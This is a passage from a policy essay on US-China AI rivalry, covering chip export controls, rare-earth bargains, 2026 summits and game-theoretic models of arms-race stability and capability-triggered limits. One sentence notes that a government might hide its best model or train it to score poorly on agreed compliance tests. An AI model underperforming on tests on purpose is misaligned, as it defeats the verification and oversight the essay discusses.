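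Smuggling adds an uncertain number of chips to China's supply. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates from press reports and other indirect evidence that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The lowest figure would hardly matter to a country of China's size, while the highest could rival Huawei's annual production.

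Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them in. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how firms such as Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow China to buy. An export lawyer told the publication that the training may have happened outside China.

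Chinese developers have repeatedly described chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the best American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said American companies could devote far more computing power to research, while Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers. Moonshot has forecast that losing all its overseas computing power would double the time between its major models. Developers have a motive to blame shortages for disappointing results, but admitting weakness also makes it harder to attract customers and investors.

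The evidence that controls reduce China's supply of chips is fairly strong, but it is much less clear how far they have lengthened the American lead in models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 rules. The measured gap has stayed at several months for most of the period, which doesn't show whether controls do little or have kept Chinese models from catching up. Controls also take time to work because companies stockpile chips and use them for years.

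A government that expected AI to automate research would also have more to fear from a chip shortage than the current gap between models suggests.

### Trading one export control for another

China can also restrict exports. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors and missiles. In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for several of these metals.

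A few months later, in July, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had included the H20 chip in a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. If so, Washington was willing to trade the limit on this chip for industrial supplies, even though it had presented that limit as necessary for national security.

The clearest exchange came that autumn. In late September, BIS published the Affiliates Rule, under which any company at least half owned by firms on certain American restriction lists would automatically face the same restrictions. China greatly expanded its rare-earth controls in October. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan at the end of the month and agreed to a one-year truce. BIS then suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year (BIS, 2025), and China suspended its new controls.

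The United States and China gained time but settled little. In November 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths. A year later, China was still deciding whether to renew its suspension of new rare earth controls. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its own suspension of the 50% Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026).

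The new American rule on rented chips appeared within a week of those extensions. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). But the following week the ministry also extended until 27 January a separate suspension of its controls on mineral exports to the United States, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The tighter chip controls have not ended the truce so far, though China may be saving its strongest response for later.

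Short renewals make this kind of bargain workable because neither government has to trust the other for long. If one breaks the terms, the other can restore its restrictions within weeks. The arrangement gives less assurance to a company planning a factory, or to a government deciding whether to give up a source of military power for ten years. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, before the suspensions run out.

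### What the two governments have agreed about AI

The AI talks of 2026 have gone further than many observers expected, but they have not covered the size of training runs or the number of chips. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, said that Trump's May meeting with Xi in Beijing had helped put AI issues on a more pragmatic footing. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina, was more cautious and described the new channels for dialogue as having "uncertain promise".

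The July talks, where the Chinese side reportedly defended distillation, were at least partly about commercial rivalry rather than shared dangers. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

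Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted people to be involved in any major military action, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

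The timing of the promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is evidence against the strongest claim, that chip controls rule out cooperation on AI. But the promise barely changes the two countries' relative power, because neither has to stop building anything. A government could also remove the human approval step from a weapon's software without outsiders noticing, and both governments have their own reasons to want commanders in charge of their weapons.

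A limit on AI development would require much more of China than a deal on tariffs and minerals. Customs officers can see whether a shipment of magnets has arrived, and a government that does not get what it was promised can retaliate before it has lost much. If one side secretly broke a limit on training, the other might find out only after the balance of power had changed. Success in trading tariffs and minerals is therefore weak evidence that China would accept a permanent cap on its AI. China would have shown that willingness by accepting inspections or stopping a project it could have completed, but the published results of the 2026 meetings include nothing of that kind.

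### Chinese views of rules made in Washington

China's government is open to some international AI rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for keeping AI under human control and for testing and assessing risks. It also opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures to disrupt supply chains. A regime that the United States and its allies set up while withholding chips from China would closely resemble what the initiative opposed.

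In 2025 China proposed an international body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, at a conference there in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining an advantage, and that further curbs would backfire. If Chinese leaders believe this, they will see an American offer as a sign of weakness and wait for a better one.

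Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage (Ma 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*). They would have reason to say this whether or not the leverage was working. Such public statements are also part of the negotiation, so they are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would accept in private.

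Some Chinese scientists have supported demanding limits when they helped to write them. In March 2024, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Chinese and Western colleagues in Beijing to propose several red lines for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Such scientists advise the government but do not decide its policy. Still, their position suggests that China may object less to having rules than to who sets them. Its government would probably find it easiest to accept an agreement that was joint from the start and included some relief from chip controls.

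### Withholding chips, sharing them or selling just enough

The case for strict controls is that they preserve the leader's advantage in chips while it works on safety, and give it something to trade. A rival short of chips has more reason to accept limits in exchange for more, and China has already made concessions to get an American export control suspended. This is roughly why Amodei wants to coordinate with China while keeping the controls.

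However, the leader cannot both keep the extra lead that controls provide and trade the controls away. In the running example, lifting a control that had lowered the rival's future chance of winning by 10 percentage points would transfer 1.52 from the leader to the rival. The exchange benefits both only if what the rival offers in return prevents something wasteful, such as an unsafe race. A leader that regards its lead as the main source of safety may never find an offer good enough, and a rival that realises this has no reason to make an offer.

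Opponents argue that the controls could provoke the race that Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid. On this view, every new restriction strengthens Chinese officials who say the country must become independent whatever it takes. Controls also reduce trade in which both countries have a stake, which removes one reason for restraint. But China had made technological self-reliance a national goal years before October 2022, so it is hard to know how much of its push for self-reliance the controls caused. Unrestricted sales would also quickly reduce an advantage that the leader could use in negotiations.

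Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, favoured selling China enough chips to keep it dependent. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips are slower to move to Huawei's, and Huawei earns less money to improve its products. The United States also keeps the option of cutting off supplies in a crisis. A complete embargo removes that threat because there are no deliveries left to stop.

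China can see this plan too, which weakens it. Lutnick said on television in July 2025 that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology, and Beijing soon discouraged companies from buying the H20. It later did much the same with the H200. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026), yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that he had pressed his own staff to approve sales faster. In August, China began to admit a limited number under its own import licences. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) put the American-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips each for ByteDance and Tencent, most of which had to stay outside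 the mainland.

Those two allowances alone would have matched Kessler's upper estimate for Huawei's production in 2025, and each H200 is more powerful than Huawei's best chip of that year. Sales on that scale would have strengthened China considerably before they made it dependent. To protect its chip industry, Beijing restricted them and gave up computing power that its companies wanted. This also made chips less valuable as a concession, since a government gains little by offering something the other side has decided not to accept. Rented computing power abroad may be worth more to China, because its companies were using it heavily until the new rule.

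### Why a licence is a weak payment

If China accepted limits on its AI in exchange for chips, it would have to consider how long the deliveries would last. In the earlier example, a rival that expected to catch up needed about 0.15 a round on top of its usual 0.24 to accept a permanent limit. The extra amount was worth 3.04 in total. If there is a 10 per cent chance each round that the leader stops providing it for good, it is worth only about 1.05, and the leader would have to raise it to 0.44 a round to make up the difference. If the chance is 25 per cent, the leader would have to raise it to 0.87, which together with the rival's usual 0.24 is more than there is to divide.

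China has good reason to assume a high risk of reversal. In less than two years and under one president, the United States stopped H20 sales, allowed them again, opened the way for sales of the much better H200, and then closed off rented access. BIS issued the H200 rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the government change controls without prior notice, so a later official could withdraw the permission just as quickly.

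Even the present administration has been divided. The Commerce Department said in its announcement (BIS, 2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and ordered the November rule. McGuire told the Wall Street Journal that this was unprecedented and showed how hard Commerce had resisted. A Chinese negotiator would have to ask which department's policy would still apply in six months. Nvidia's withdrawal adds another difficulty, because the government can license a sale but normally lets the company decide whether to make it.

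Delivered chips are much better compensation for a rival's concessions than a licence to buy more, because they stay useful for several years whatever the leader does next. But a large initial delivery would leave the leader with less to withhold if the rival cheated. Rented computing power is a good reward for continued compliance because the leader can switch it off on the day it finds a violation, but that also makes it poor compensation for a permanent sacrifice.

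Congress could make the controls more permanent. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. Such a law would protect the controls from a president who wanted to lift them in exchange for soybean purchases. It would also make it harder for a president to offer to lift them in return for real limits on AI, because China would have to believe that Congress would agree.

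The Jackson–Vanik amendment shows how long such a law can outlast its purpose. Congress passed it in 1974 to deny normal trade terms to communist countries that restricted emigration. Within weeks, the Soviet Union rejected its trade agreement with the United States. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia let people leave, and American presidents repeatedly certified its compliance or waived the requirement. Congress still did not end the amendment's application to Russia until 2012.

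A law could instead set the terms for lifting the controls in advance. Congress might authorise the export of a fixed number of chips for each year in which inspectors confirmed that China was keeping an agreed limit. A new president could not repeal the law alone, so it would be worth more to China than a licence. But if an American official decided whether the inspectors were satisfied, China would still have to guess what the next official would do.

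## What fast AI progress changes in the bargain

A law that released chips to China once a year would be slow compared with AI progress. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. Power could then shift before diplomats could respond. But both sides would also have far more wealth to share, which might make them less willing to fight over it.

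### Spreading the same shift over more time

In the running example, the rising side's chance of winning a war increases from 0.3 to 0.6, and fighting now is worth 11.2 to the declining side. The table shows what happens if the same shift takes longer. These numbers, like the others in this section, are illustrations and not estimates for the United States and China.

| Rounds the shift takes | Most the declining side can get by waiting | Agreement possible? |
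|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.88 | No |
| 2 | 11.34 | Yes |
| 3 | 11.77 | Yes |

Delay helps because the rising side can hand over all the benefits in each round before it reaches full strength. More frequent summits would not have the same effect. If the governments met three times during a shift that still took one round, the declining side would collect no more benefits beforehand and would still prefer to fight. The extra meetings would help only if they produced something that changed the figures, such as a limit on the rise or a payment in advance.

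Governments usually need a long time to put such measures in place. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, came into force nearly 21 months after formal talks began, even though the two countries had years of experience inspecting each other's arsenals. The Washington Naval Treaty also came into force 21 months after its conference opened. Most current estimates put the American lead in AI at less than half that long.

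Governments can move faster when there is little to inspect. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finished negotiating the Partial Test Ban Treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, and it came into force that October. But they had been discussing a ban since 1958 and could detect most of the forbidden tests from a distance. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that arms control with serious verification took years of negotiation and research, while the balance between AI companies regularly changes within weeks or months.

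If AI progress accelerated, a few calm years would be weak evidence that the two governments could accept what came next. Krainin found that a shift in power may cause a war only after some delay. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning a war goes from 0.30 to 0.32 in the next round and then to 0.62. No lasting agreement is possible, but the declining side would rather wait one round than attack at once, because it can take the first round's benefits and then fight with almost the same chance of winning. Waiting is worth 11.34 to it, compared with 11.2 for attacking at once.

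### When future benefits outgrow present ones

Growth makes what the rising side can hand over today a smaller part of what is at stake, as in the earlier example where the benefits tripled. Even slow growth can prevent an agreement. Suppose the rising side's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.56 in one round. Without growth, waiting is worth up to 11.49 to the declining side, which is more than fighting is worth, so peace is possible. If the benefits grow by 4 per cent a round whether or not there is a war, fighting is worth 46.67 to the declining side and waiting at most 46.45, so every agreement fails.

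Steady growth has a limited effect on whether peace is possible. In this example, 4 per cent growth lowers the largest shift that an agreement can survive from about 0.28 to 0.26, and faster growth could not lower it below 0.25. Growth has a much larger effect on the payment needed when the shift exceeds that limit. If the chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.6, then without growth the declining side needs an extra 0.32 to prefer peace. With growth it needs 2.85, nearly three times everything the two sides have to divide in the first round.

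The rising side would have to borrow that much or pay in company shares, and either would work only if investors expected the growth. An AI boom would make peace easier only if a war would end the boom, as in the earlier example of the destroyed chip factories.

### Whether abundance removes the reason to fight

The calculations so far treat each extra unit of benefit as equally valuable. But a country that is already extremely rich may care little about becoming richer. Suppose the value of an amount *c* is *c*/(1 + *c*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off toward 1. Two states each have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 per cent of the total and leave the loser with nothing.

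If the total is 1, the winner keeps 0.8, worth 0.44. An even chance of winning is therefore worth 0.22, the same as a guaranteed share of about 29 per cent. If the total is 100, the winner keeps 80, worth 0.99. An even chance of winning is then worth 0.49, the same as a guaranteed share of only about 1 per cent, so both states would prefer almost any division to a war.

Abundance also weakens the temptation to break an agreement. If the stronger state has 99 of the 100 units and takes the last one, the value of what it has rises only from 0.9900 to 0.9901. A small penalty or some public embarrassment could be enough to deter it. The agreement still depends on the stronger state's restraint, but the state now gives up very little by holding back.

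Drexler develops this idea in the essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, whose title refers to futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. He considers a thousandfold expansion of resources and assumes that each doubling of a state's resources is worth about the same to it. Suppose two states each hold half of today's resources. One state can safely accept half of the larger total, or try to seize 90 per cent of it and risk the expansion never happening. It would accept a risk of up to 59 per cent if total resources were going to grow by half, but only about 8 per cent if they were going to grow a thousandfold.

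Drexler adds that leaders have to see the expansion as a single decision. If resources doubled ten times and governments argued over each doubling separately, the total would still grow about a thousandfold, but each argument would look like an ordinary contest over shares. This partly conflicts with the case for slower change, because a gradual shift gives governments more time to adjust but may also hide how much they could gain together.

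The strongest objection is that governments compete not only for wealth but also for security and status, which do not become abundant. When one state gains power over another, the other loses it. Suppose each state partly values its share of power, and a war would transfer the loser's share to the winner without destroying any of it. With a total of 100 and the same even chance of winning, the smallest share that each would accept instead of fighting rises quickly.

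| Part of each state's value that comes from power | Smallest share it would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Half | 9% |
| Four fifths | 38% |
| All | 50% |

In the last case, there is no bargaining surplus, however rich the world becomes. Drexler acknowledges that some people value power over others for its own sake and that this remains a problem. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that abundance affects the motive for conflict but does not provide security. States would also need working defences and ways to check that nobody was preparing an attack. He thinks advanced AI could eventually provide both by designing and producing defensive systems at very large scale.

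The order in which these capabilities arrive may be a problem. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (Drexler, 2025) describes an expected sequence of secure software, then better verification tools, then much greater manufacturing capacity, and finally large-scale defence, which depends on the other three. A state with the first two could already have a considerable advantage in cyber operations, and one with the third could build weapons as well as defences. The period of greatest danger could therefore come before the defences meant to end it are in place.

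### Agreements made before anyone knows who will win

Two states that do not know which of them will come out ahead can insure each other. Suppose one of them will be able to take the entire total of 100, and each has an even chance of being that one. With the same measure of value as before, this gamble is worth 0.495 to each. If they agree in advance that the loser will keep 20, each state's expected value almost doubles, to 0.97.

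The parties could not easily make this deal later, because the winner would have nothing to gain from it. Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* says the start of very rapid AI progress may be the last time when nobody knows the outcome of some crucial contests. It argues that agreements made before the outcomes are known tend to reflect mutual benefit, whereas later ones reflect bargaining power.

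The more there will be to share, the less uncertain the two sides have to be about who will win before they agree to share it. If the total were 1, a state would accept the same guarantee of 20 per cent for the loser only if it thought its own chance of winning was below 75 per cent. If the total were 100, it would accept even if 99 per cent sure of winning, because it would give up so little in that case. An American government confident of staying ahead might therefore refuse an early agreement if it expected modest gains from AI, but sign one if it expected enormous gains.

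Drexler thinks no government can justifiably be that confident, because rivals may have secret or stolen systems, and weapons that perform well in tests may fail in a real war. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that went undetected in critical American infrastructure for years. A state that became sure of losing might attack, so an agreement would ideally be in force before either side knew the result.

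Signing an agreement early does not make it enforceable. Forethought's longer paper, *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, accepts that a power-sharing deal between countries would need much stronger enforcement than exists now. A winner that cared mainly about wealth would give up very little by keeping its word, but one that cared about power would give up a great deal.

Forethought also recommends safeguards against foolish deals. The parties would have to show that they understood the agreement, they could stake only a limited fraction of future resources, and agreements that had clearly been a mistake from the start could be cancelled. The last safeguard would be risky between great powers, because a winner that wanted to keep everything could claim that the agreement had always been a mistake, and there might be nobody who could overrule it.

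### Limits that depend on measured capabilities

Governments could also sign an agreement now whose limits take effect only when AI reaches a specified level of capability. For example, inspections might begin once any model can do a certain amount of AI research without help, and larger training runs might have to stop once AI reaches a higher level. Governments would then finish the slow work of negotiation and ratification before the limits were needed. Leaders who doubt that AI will ever reach those levels might sign because they expect to lose nothing.

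Brundage argues that threats to enforce rules are more credible if they include a range of responses, each with a clear trigger. The responses might start with tariffs or an end to chip exports and go as far as military action in extreme cases. In his view, such enforcement differs from a preventive attack because the target would have broken a rule that everyone knew in advance. A target that disputed the measurement used to show a violation might see little difference.

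The trigger would have to be set well below the level that governments feared. Epoch AI's index of leading models was rising by 14 points a year, according to its figures from earlier in 2026. If inspectors needed three months to confirm a result, models could gain another 3.5 points. If a company had also used the model privately for 15 weeks, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, that delay would add about four more. Faster progress would require an even lower trigger, and so more restrictions on systems that were not yet dangerous.

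Drexler suggests that objective technical benchmarks could verify compliance without exposing how a system works. But a government might hide its best model or train it to score poorly on the agreed tests. It would have the strongest reason to do this just before it reached the trigger.

The two sides would also want different kinds of limit. A leader that wanted to preserve its lead would prefer that everyone stop on the same date. A rival would prefer that everyone stop at the same level of capability, because if it were six months behind, it could reach that level about six months later and draw even. The leader might accept a limit on capability anyway if it cared more about the danger beyond that level than about staying ahead, or if it would still have more chips.

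### When racing is the better choice for each side

A trigger works only if both governments would rather comply with it than keep racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), models this choice as a simple game in which two identical countries each decide whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. Exactly one country gets AGI first. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm, *h*, because the resulting AGI is more dangerous.

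Let *F* be the benefit of being first and *S* the benefit of being second. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*F* − *S*) > *h*.

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. When this gain exceeds the harm, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each country's best choice leaves both worse off than mutual restraint would. Suppose *F* is 10, *S* is 2, *x* is 0.2 and *h* is 2. Both countries get 6 if neither accelerates and 4 if both do. But a country that accelerates alone gets 6.4, so a promise of restraint is not credible.

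If the harm is 3 instead of 2, accelerating alone brings only 5.4, so neither country wants to be the first to break an agreement. The agreement could still fail, because once one country accelerates, both will suffer the harm anyway and the other does better by accelerating too. With a harm of 3, each country will hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that the other will too. With a harm of 6, that threshold falls to 40 per cent.

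This second case is close to what Katzke and Futerman call a "trust dilemma". They think superintelligence fits this category because a race for it could lead to a great-power war, a loss of control or an extreme concentration of power at home. The RAND game leaves the question open, since the result depends on how much harm governments expect. Katzke and Futerman also argue that only a very rapid or sudden leap would give the first country a decisive military advantage, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a leap would therefore make being first more valuable, but they expect it would also make a loss of control more likely. Whether it encouraged restraint would depend on whether leaders gave more weight to the advantage or the risk.

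Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds, with some chance that AGI arrives in each, while both countries earn money from ordinary AI. Suppose the harm is again 2, and a country earns 0.1 more per round by keeping the normal pace than by accelerating alone, perhaps because its products are more reliable. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI is below 20 per cent a round. Above that, the final prize matters too much for restraint to be stable. Faster progress can therefore turn a stable agreement into a race even if the prize and the harm stay the same.

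The assumption about earnings is questionable, because a company that accelerates may well make more money. In that case, restraint can survive if each country threatens to accelerate permanently after the other does, both earn more when neither accelerates than when both do, and AGI is unlikely in any one round. But the threat works only if a country can detect cheating in time to respond, and it can't retaliate once AGI has arrived and the race is over.

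The game leaves out other things that matter for an AI lead. In it, the countries are identical, know the same facts and agree about the risks, and neither can attack the other or pay it to slow down. Abraham and colleagues also note that a country may gain by being second if it can copy the first country's work, which would make racing less attractive. This is a real possibility, since China has a record of following American models closely.

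### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps sees uncertainty about rivals as the main danger. She compares the period before AGI with the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Getting through the period before AGI quickly would leave less time for rivals to misjudge each other. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a military exercise.

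Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself. Companies used to hold some models back for many months of testing, but by 2025 they often gave outside testers only days or weeks. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another too quickly for people to intervene. The Cold War became more stable only after a long period of diplomacy and new thinking about deterrence, and he thinks a fast transition to AGI would not allow time for that.

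They may both be right about the risks they describe. Suppose each round of an uncertain period carries a 2 per cent risk of accidental war. The total risk is about 18 per cent over ten rounds and 6 per cent over three, which supports Kreps. But if shortening the period to three rounds raised the risk to more than about 6.5 per cent a round, it would be more dangerous than the ten-round period.

Kreps is mainly concerned with hidden information, but fast AI progress can make the commitment problem worse by compressing a shift in power from three rounds of bargaining into one. Better forecasts would help mainly in crises where both governments wanted peace but misread each other.

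In September 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to Brundage's forecast.

Kreps's argument also depends on moderate openness. Governments would need to see test results and know roughly how much computing power their rivals were using. She suggests that audits of hardware and records of energy use could reveal this without full inspections. But even complete openness could make a close race worse by showing both sides that a little more speed would put them ahead.
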